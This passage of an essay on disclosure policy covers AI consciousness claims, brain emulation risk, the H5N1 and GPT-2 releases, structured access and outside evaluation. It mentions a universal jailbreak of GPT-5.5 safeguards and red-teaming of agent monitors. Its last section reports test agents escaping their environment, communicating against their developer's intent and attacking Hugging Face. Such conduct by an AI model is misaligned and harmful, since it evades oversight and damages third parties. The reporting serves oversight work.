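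A panel therefore needs members who disagree, and it should publish each member's verdict alongside the theory that member holds. Butlin and Lappas suggest that outside organisations audit consciousness research, and that each auditor serve several competing companies so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Even so, experts without a stake may be scarce. Lappas works at Conscium, a London company with an interest in AI consciousness, and Conscium also funded Butlin's work on the paper.

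"Authorities" are not automatically safe recipients either. A government that learned how to build a capable conscious system might want to use it.

### Checking a claim of consciousness from outside

An outsider can test a model's hacking ability by giving it a network to attack, but can't establish whether it is conscious by asking it. A language model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, and a company can train its chatbot to deny being conscious. The fourteen indicators mostly concern what happens inside a system, so an assessor has to examine its design. Someone trying to copy the system would want the same design, so the information needed to check for consciousness overlaps unusually heavily with the information needed for copying.

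Independent replication is also ethically awkward, because a second laboratory would have to create another system that might suffer. Butlin and Lappas suggest borrowing from the rules for animal experiments, under which scientists should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and refine procedures to reduce harm. On that approach, several assessors should share one set of tests on one system, preferably a simple one.

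The laboratory could still publish the indicators it found, the strength of the evidence, the theories it relied on and how the assessors voted, while keeping the code, weights and training method private. Some risk would remain, since a copyist might use the indicators as targets. But if the laboratory published nothing, nobody outside could catch a mistake. The researchers who withheld the sequence of a supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin made their own error harder to find, and a laboratory that wrongly believed its system was conscious could do the same.

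Companies could also use the principle to hide evidence that a product *is* conscious. Butlin and Lappas warn that a company may have a strong commercial incentive to ignore such evidence if it would hinder the product's release. The company could then claim it was keeping quiet to prevent copying. This would be a poor excuse, because knowing that a laboratory suspects its system is conscious would help a copyist very little. Laboratories should disclose the suspicion promptly, even if they never disclose the design.

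### What brain emulation can do in 2026

For anyone who accepts computational functionalism, an accurate software copy of a human brain would be one of the strongest candidates for a conscious AI. It might also be powerful, so brain emulation could lead developers to create AI that threatens humanity or to mistreat AI that merits moral consideration. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that developers should avoid both.

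Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation produces them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. The model would probably make one up, while an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

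Emulating a brain requires recordings of its neural activity, a map of the connections between its neurons (a *connectome*) and a computer model that combines the two. The table shows how much recording and mapping has been done, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* and The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

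| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded, cell by cell | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About 50% | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% | Images complete, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | Over 100,000 | About 1% | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 2% | About one cubic millimetre |
| Human | About 86 billion | Almost none | About one cubic millimetre |

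Even the high percentages overstate the quality of the recordings, because most are too slow or too short. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while detecting each electrical pulse. Mapping has advanced faster. The first worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects have cut that to about $100, though mouse neurons still cost more than $1,000 each to map.

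Brain models are at an early stage, and Schons does not consider any of them fully accurate. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but Schons describes the digital worms' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. A fly model with more than 127,000 neurons reproduces known circuits for feeding and grooming.

Later projects have mainly made the models bigger. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, that has nearly ten million neurons and ran on a Japanese supercomputer in 2025. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that a German team has run a network of 20 billion neurons, as large as the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said that scientists can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't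 make simulations of the brain". The Brighter Side reports that a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick likewise concludes that the main obstacle is measuring a living brain well enough.

New projects keep starting. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though questions remain about whether it is useful or feasible. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that scientists could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He expects the first human brain to run on a computer within a few decades.

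### Why partial success might do harm

Some writers on AI risk think that emulation research will do harm unless it succeeds completely. Their argument has five steps.

1. A complete emulation of a decent person would be extremely valuable. It would presumably share human values, and it could improve its own abilities and help prevent an AI catastrophe.
2. Nobody will get there in one jump. Electrical signals between neurons take milliseconds, and scientists understand them fairly well. Long-term learning also involves changes in gene activity and cell shape over hours or days, which are much harder to measure. Researchers will therefore reproduce some brain functions long before others.
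3. Ability is easier to reproduce than good character. A model could learn and plan well while lacking whatever makes people care about each other.
4. Researchers will fill the gaps with machine learning, adjusting the model until it performs well. This makes it more capable without making it much more human.
5. AI companies are better than neuroscientists at turning a partial insight into a powerful system. They could take a working model of mouse cortex, enlarge it many times over and train it like any other AI.

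On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would make the world more dangerous. A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Let *V* be the benefit of a complete emulation, *p* the chance that a project achieves one in time for it to matter, and *H* the harm its partial results do along the way. The harm occurs whether or not the project finishes, so the project is worthwhile only if

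*pV* > *H*.

If a complete emulation would do five times as much good as the partial results do harm, *p* has to be above 20%. Few projects could claim a probability that high, because human emulation is probably decades away and AI is advancing quickly.

The weak point is *H*. AI seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience beyond the original idea of artificial neural networks. People who make this argument concede this, but say that neuroscience hasn't yet discovered much worth borrowing. That may be true, but the fifth step is still a prediction with little evidence behind it. They also point to Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist has talked of finding the brain's "core algorithm". This shows that somebody would try to use such results, but not that they would succeed.

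### A single sealed project

If partial results are the danger, one team could in principle do all the work in secret and announce nothing until it had a complete emulation. People who make the partial-emulation argument doubt, with good reason, that this would work.

The project would be too big to hide easily. By one rough estimate, scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and a workforce of 1,500 to 4,000 at its peak. If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, the invented rate used in the earlier calculation, a staff of 1,500 would almost certainly leak something within a year. The research before the scan would take much longer, and people who left during it would remember which methods had worked.

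The team also could not skip the dangerous stages by trying to copy a brain without understanding it. Any technique that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and the team would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain and build partial models to see what was missing. It would learn things worth stealing in the process.

A secret project would also have trouble knowing whether it had succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard tests of whether an emulation is faithful. A team working in secret could mistake a convincing simulation for a person, and no outsider could correct the mistake.

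Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, accepts that emulation could in principle come first, given a "giant perfectly-secret" project and unlimited time before anyone builds human-level AI by another route, but neither condition is realistic.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Steven Byrnes studies what neuroscience can contribute to AI safety. He agrees that anyone trying to emulate a brain would probably work out how it learns first, and that somebody would then use those learning methods to build AI before the emulation was ready. But he still supports *connectomics*, the mapping of connections between neurons.

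He thinks more maps of the cortex would reveal little about how it learns because a map, like the weights of a trained AI model, records the result of learning and gives only indirect evidence of the process. Scientists have also already published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and, he guesses, hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, all of which would remain available if the next map were withheld.

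Byrnes's other reason is that maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks are central to human social instincts, could help make AI safe. AI developers train their systems with rewards, and these parts of the brain help determine what a person finds rewarding. If engineers understood how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to give an AI something similar. Byrnes wants scientists to understand these drives well before anyone understands the cortex, because otherwise people will have powerful learning methods without knowing how to make the resulting AI care about anyone.

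Most researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning systems instead. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also complain that existing maps of the cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They call these maps "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient".

Byrnes's case changes the inequality. If maps of the brain's innate drives bring a safety benefit *B* even when nobody ever completes an emulation, a mapping project is worthwhile if

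*B* + *pV* > *H*,

and Byrnes thinks that *H* is small for maps alone. His critics answer that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex and would make partial emulations easier to build. They also doubt that knowledge of human drives would be enough to control an AI far more intelligent than people.

Byrnes has the better case on maps of the cortex, because much similar material is already public. His case for *B* is more speculative, because nobody has yet used a map of the hypothalamus to make AI safer. Maps of innate drives could also have harmful uses. For example, interrogators would want to know which circuits produce fear and trust.

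The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes the size of both the benefit and the harm. It argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI and are not obviously more trustworthy. By its rough calculation, made with help from an AI model, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. If so, there is not much point in either funding this research for AI safety or hiding it. But the calculation assumes that neuroscience will continue to contribute little to AI, which the partial-emulation argument disputes.

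The answer could also change if governments restricted the training of large AI models. Speeding up AI progress by a day matters little while companies are improving their models every few months by other means. Under such restrictions, a learning method copied from the brain could be valuable to a small group with few chips, and inspectors would struggle to find such groups.

For now, a laboratory deciding what to release can check whether a partial emulation is able to learn, since that ability would make it attractive to AI developers. Most existing emulations have fixed connections and cannot learn, so publishing them carries little of this risk. Before releasing a newer model, the laboratory could train it on unfamiliar tasks, then double its size and see whether it does better. If it does, the laboratory should hold back the code and the learning rule until outside reviewers have seen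 the results. It can still publish the wiring data that the model started from.

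## Choosing what to withhold, and from whom

A laboratory can publish part of its work and withhold the rest, for example by releasing a brain emulation's wiring data but not its learning rule. From most open to most secret, the laboratory's options are full publication, delay, redaction, staged release, structured access, sharing with vetted recipients, nondisclosure by default, and not doing the work. The order is rough, since a two-year delay hides more than a light redaction, and laboratories often combine them.

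### Publishing everything

Full publication gives attackers and honest scientists the same information. It can still be the safer choice, because people who don't know about a danger may cause it by accident. According to Lewis and colleagues, this was a large part of the Australian government's reasoning about the mousepox paper. Another group might have added a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

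Open publication also exposes mistakes quickly, as OpenAI's mathematical results showed. In September 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claimed more than 100 further solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained they could not verify claims without proofs.

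OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group asked colleagues how companies should release AI-generated mathematical results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If companies still produced results, the group wanted them to publish promptly and disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

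On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online, grouped into 372 families of results. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports.

OpenAI did not release the model, the prompts or the cost of each result. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an average computing cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released statistics on its attempts, which covered about 4,000 problems and produced one family of results for roughly every eleven. Mathematicians can check a proof from its text, but they cannot check OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew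 Sutherland of MIT said people should treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Other mathematicians objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) said that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's request to stop, and called the posting of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". The complaint about volume is fair because specialists can check only so many papers at a time. However, publishing fewer of the finished proofs would have left more of them unchecked. Releasing them gradually, with the most important results first, might have helped.

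### Delaying publication

A delay protects a finding temporarily and only postpones outside checking. It fails if someone else finds the result first, or if the laboratory keeps extending the deadline. It also causes trouble when the laboratory announces a result but withholds the evidence.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results but released only two. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense of having firm foundations. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. OpenAI said that its models had produced the proof on 9 September and that it had waited for the Lean version, finished on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in the physics blogger Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. AGMAI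 replied that there was now "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further", in a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a mathematicians' social network.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Woit wrote in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other groups were using AI to derive similar documents from the code and publishing them. If so, withholding the written proof protected very little by then.

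The committee released everything on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend the earlier delay in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether it proves what the announcement claimed. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the work passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier research. It concludes that a short, fixed delay is reasonable, but the group applying it should not also set the policy. It promised no further delays until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

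Woit was not persuaded, and argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy left experts unable to challenge OpenAI's public claims. He also disputes that the proof settles the existence half of the Yang–Mills prize problem. One of his readers compared the arrangement to a preprint server that posts titles and abstracts but withholds the papers.

The committee's review was useful, but outsiders can find the same sort of fault. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's published Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code still contains a valid solution. A better reason to withhold a proof briefly is to let an assessment appear alongside it, and in that case the company should hold back its announcement too.

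Nobody in this dispute claimed that the Yang–Mills proof was dangerous. Mathematics can be dangerous, and Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, accepts secrecy for techniques that would break the encryption protecting online commerce. He objects to private companies monopolising fundamental knowledge, according to HeadTopics' *Matemáticos de élite exigen acceso abierto ante monopolio de OpenAI e IA*. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a deadline for publishing results they don't know about, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed that the company holds more unpublished breakthroughs, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*.

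### Redaction and the H5N1 papers

Redaction means removing the most dangerous passages and publishing the rest. It suits a finding whose danger lies in a few details. Readers can judge the argument and the conclusions, but they can't repeat the work unless they can get the missing parts another way. The American government tried to set up such access in 2011 but failed.

That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. H5N1 rarely spreads between people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003, though mild cases are more likely to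 go unnoticed. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The US government, which had funded the research, consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. (Lewis and colleagues describe this simply as a recommendation not to publish.) Officials were to find a way to give the details to scientists who needed them, and the journals made this a condition of their cooperation.

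In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 experts to Geneva. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they doubted that anyone could quickly set up a fair system for deciding who got the details. American officials had also found that freedom-of-information law might force them to disclose papers they held, and that export rules complicated sharing with foreign laboratories.

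The board met again at the end of March. It had a classified security briefing, revised manuscripts and new evidence about strains in the wild. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had suggested. The board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result.

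The Dutch government then required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Lewis and colleagues say that the arguments over publication remain largely unresolved. Supporters thought health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, while opponents thought the same list would make an attacker's job much easier. Both were probably right, which is why sharing the details selectively was attractive. By March 2012 that option was no longer available, and the board had to choose between publishing the methods for everyone and withholding them from the people who tracked the disease. A laboratory that hopes to redact a paper should therefore arrange who will receive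 the missing details, and under what law, before submitting it.

### Staged release and GPT-2

Staged release means publishing a result or model in steps, with a review between them. It helps when nobody knows how serious misuse will be, because each step provides evidence about the next.

OpenAI popularised the idea in AI with GPT-2. Worried about propaganda, it first released a small version with 124 million *parameters*, or weights, in February 2019. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, say that the hostile reaction made OpenAI reconsider and release the rest gradually. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

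Between stages, OpenAI worked with outside organisations to study how people might misuse the model. In one study, Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its fake news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, so by the end OpenAI was withholding only a slight improvement in credibility. OpenAI also reported minimal evidence of misuse.

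That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because careful propagandists don't advertise their tools and the most capable version was released last. Other people had also reproduced the full model before OpenAI released it. Leins and colleagues praise the effort but point out that it was voluntary and many organisations could not afford to do the same. A staged release also needs a stopping rule. Unless the laboratory says beforehand what evidence would make it withhold the next stage, outsiders can't tell whether a review could have changed the decision.

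### Structured access and hacking models

Structured access lets people use a system under conditions set by its owner, who keeps the only copy. OpenAI adopted it for GPT-3 in 2020, when it sold access over the internet and kept the weights. The owner can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and fix faults for every user at once. Outside scientists can run their own tests, but they can't examine the model's inner workings, and they may be unable to repeat a test if the owner changes or withdraws the model.

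In 2026 companies set stricter limits on access to models that are unusually good at hacking. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to give them time to find and fix flaws in important software before others had similar tools. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

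OpenAI's arrangement relies on two barriers, either of which can fail. The company decides who may use the full abilities, and software refuses dangerous requests from everyone else. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, experts found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round them, in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify that the final version worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

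Giving access only to large organisations also leaves out many defenders. A small hospital has software to protect but is unlikely to be among a developer's chosen partners. It benefits only if those partners find flaws in the products it uses and the makers send out fixes. Developers should therefore set a goal for the restricted period that outsiders can measure, such as the number of serious flaws that users have patched. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so the restriction may help only for a short time.

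### Vetted recipients and Microsoft's screening data

When outsiders need the data itself, a laboratory can give copies to people it has checked. They can then test the finding much more thoroughly than they could through a website, but the laboratory loses control of each copy, as Meta did with LLaMA.

A Microsoft-led team used a more careful version of this approach for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. The team found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of these proteins that the software often missed. It worked confidentially with the software's makers for months before publishing, and the updated programs caught on average 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to function.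 The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

The published paper explains the weakness and the extent of the fix. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Scientists who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. Under the plan, IBBIS can declassify material that is no longer dangerous and, if IBBIS closes, hand the archive to another body.

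This is roughly what the H5N1 papers lacked. Microsoft's team had a recipient and a set of rules in place before publication, and the host was neither the authors' employer nor a government department. Unlike the secrecy in the botulinum case, the arrangement also lets outside scientists look for errors. The weak point is the review of applicants, which may exclude good scientists from less famous institutions if it is too strict, or approve someone careless if it is too lenient. IBBIS could help outsiders judge this by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and how long it takes to answer.

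### Nondisclosure by default

Under the options so far, someone has to argue for secrecy. MIRI, the research institute that studied Szilard, reversed that burden in November 2018, when it announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision to do so.

MIRI was looking for ways to build AI systems that people could understand and control, but it worried that the same insights might help others build more powerful systems before anyone knew how to make them safe. It also believed its researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share. This is reasonable, because people who expect to publish everything may avoid a dangerous subject even when somebody ought to study it.

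In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme had "largely failed" and would no longer be its main focus. MIRI later moved most of its effort into public communication and policy. It continued to publish some theoretical work, but much of the secret research remains unpublished.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the policy prevented any harm. They also cannot learn much from the failure, so another group may spend years on the same dead ends. Nondisclosure by default can help contain idea hazards, against which redaction does little, but only colleagues who already share the work's assumptions can check it. A laboratory that adopts such a policy should give at least one sceptical outsider access to everything and set a date for reconsidering each result. A failed approach will often be safe to describe once the laboratory has abandoned it.

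### Not doing the work

Choosing not to pursue a result gives the strongest protection against leaks and theft, because the laboratory has nothing to leak or steal, but it doesn't prevent someone else from discovering the same thing. Outsiders have no result to check, though they can still examine the laboratory's reasons for stopping.

Withholding makes most sense when scientists can already predict what an experiment would show. Lewis and colleagues report that a second group at the mousepox researchers' own institution thought the outcome was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If the group was right, the experiment gave attackers a demonstration and told defenders little that they couldn't have worked out. However, results often look predictable only after the experiment has been done.

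Stopping a project too late can be worse than not starting it. After the mousepox paper, stories circulated about researchers who had obtained surprising and possibly hazardous results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. Throwing out the stocks prevents their misuse, but if the researchers publish nothing, the next laboratory may make the same discovery without warning. Such a team could at least tell a biosafety authority in confidence what other laboratories should avoid.

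### Questions, failures and scores

Testing AI models involves the same choice on a smaller scale. The test questions, the detailed record of what the model did, and the overall score each need different treatment.

Test questions need to stay out of training data until the test is over. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten problems that eleven mathematicians drew from their own research and released in February 2026. The problems had never appeared on the internet before, and AI systems had a week to solve them. Publishing the questions did no harm because the test was not meant for reuse. An evaluator who wants to compare models over several years needs a private set, and running that set on a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. Evaluators therefore need an agreement that the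 company will not keep the questions or train on them.

Secret test questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers, and the public can't report problems in questions it hasn't seen. A good compromise is to publish a representative sample, have a second group check the rest, and release old questions as new ones replace them.

*Detailed failures* most resemble a dangerous research finding. A transcript of a model being tricked into helping with an attack may serve as instructions, but outsiders need to know that the trick worked and how hard it was to find. The AI Security Institute's result on GPT-5.5 is a good example, since "a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work" shows how weak the safeguard was without giving the method. The developer should get the full transcript immediately. The evaluator can publish more after a fix, if the trick doesn't work on other models. For a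 dangerous skill, such as planning an attack, the evaluator may also want to report one combined result for all subtasks, because separate results would show attackers where the model helps most.

Overall scores rarely help anyone misuse a model, so the case for publishing them is strong. Readers need context to interpret a score, starting with how many attempts the model had. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) of solving it at least once in five independent tries. If someone picks out the correct answer, the model looks more than three times as good. OpenAI disclosed that for some First Proof problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Readers can therefore discount the result, but they would need the number of attempts on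 each problem to know by how much.

Scores also need a date and a record of changes. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, withdrawn it and republished it with different test results, which seemed to favour the model. Some figures changed again later. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the post for reasons unrelated to the scores. The changes may have been honest corrections, but someone who read the post afterwards would not have known that the figures had changed. A dated note beside each altered figure would have told readers this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

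### Which option suits which finding

The table gives a starting point for each kind of finding. The last column matters most for checking, because a laboratory can usually publish something safely even under a very secretive option.

| Kind of finding | Option to try first | What to publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof or scientific result with no plausible misuse | Full publication | Everything, including the failures |
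| Flaw in software or a device that the maker can fix | Delay until most users have the fix, with a deadline | A warning to users if the deadline passes without a fix |
| Study whose danger lies in a few settings or steps | Redaction, with a way for approved scientists to get the rest | Conclusions, error rates and the reason for each omission |
| General-purpose AI model with uncertain risks | Staged release | The evidence that would stop the next stage |
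| AI model with a dangerous skill that defenders also need | Structured access | Overall test scores and the rules for getting access |
| Data that others need to build or check a defence | Vetted recipients, in tiers | Summary results and figures on accepted and refused requests |
| Identifiable patient recordings | Structured access, with outsiders' tests run where the data are stored | Results that don't identify anyone |
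| Powerful idea with no known defence | Nondisclosure, with an outside reviewer and a review date | That the programme exists, and later its dead ends |
| Experiment that would mainly help attackers | Not doing the work | The reasons for stopping, if they don't give the idea away |
| Questions for a test that evaluators will reuse | Nondisclosure until the questions are retired | A sample, the scoring method and the overall scores |
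| Evidence that a product is unsafe | Full publication of the danger, with any method of attack redacted | How serious the problem is and whom it affects |

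## Letting outside evaluators see and report secret results

A company can let outsiders check a secret result by showing it to a few independent experts, who then tell the public what they concluded. Everyone else has to trust the experts instead of the company. Whether that trust is justified, and how far, depends on the experts' agreement with the company, because even an honest expert can mislead the public if she sees only what the company selects or needs its permission to publish.

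### From reading reports to working inside

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sometimes does this by checking a company's own document. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, submitted written questions and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. For a 2026 report on automated research, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

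A reviewer who has read the hidden passages can say whether they change the argument. But the company still chooses what the document covers, and the reviewer may never hear about a problem that nobody wrote down. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, is more likely to find such a problem. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published that October, also found weaknesses.

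In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for outside evaluation but does not specify how it should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves.

### The terms that decide independence

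Money is the most obvious threat to evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Fees can create a similar conflict, and some evaluators refuse them. METR also has its own funding, with around $71 million committed in the six months to August 2026. But it needs access, which only the companies can give, and they choose whom to invite.

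*What the evaluator may see* varies. She might have only the product that customers use, or a version with its safeguards switched off, or the saved copies (*checkpoints*) that show how the model changed during training. Someone who tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards on may learn only that it refuses to hack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define it. A company that says it gave outsiders "deep access" also leaves unclear what they could see.

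It matters whom an evaluator may interview, because employees know things that are not in the files, such as which test the company dropped and who objected. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). They are less likely to do so if their employer picks the interviewees or listens in.

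Who controls the text of an evaluator's report depends on the company's rights over it. A right to comment lets the company point out mistakes, but the evaluator can ignore the comments. A right to redact lets it remove particular information, and a right to approve lets it stop the whole report.

A company can use even a right to redact to hide an embarrassing finding if it can call almost anything confidential. It helps if the agreement narrowly defines what the company may remove and lets the evaluator say publicly that she disagrees with a redaction. She can say that the missing passage matters to her conclusion without revealing it, and a company that expects such a statement has a reason to redact less.

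### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR to assess how the models had behaved.

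Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

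The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company was investigating and fixing the problem. The investigation also didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The report therefore details what the agents did but doesn't assess whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

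#### Six days over three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. A transcript, in the table, is the record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Evidence available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
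| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full message board | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but with most of the attackers' activity missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full message board | A nearly complete record of the main message board |

The investigators discovered the gap on their second visit, when they picked 100 messages from the board at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could match only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. For the third visit it used a simpler rule and handed over the transcripts of agents that had accessed the message board.

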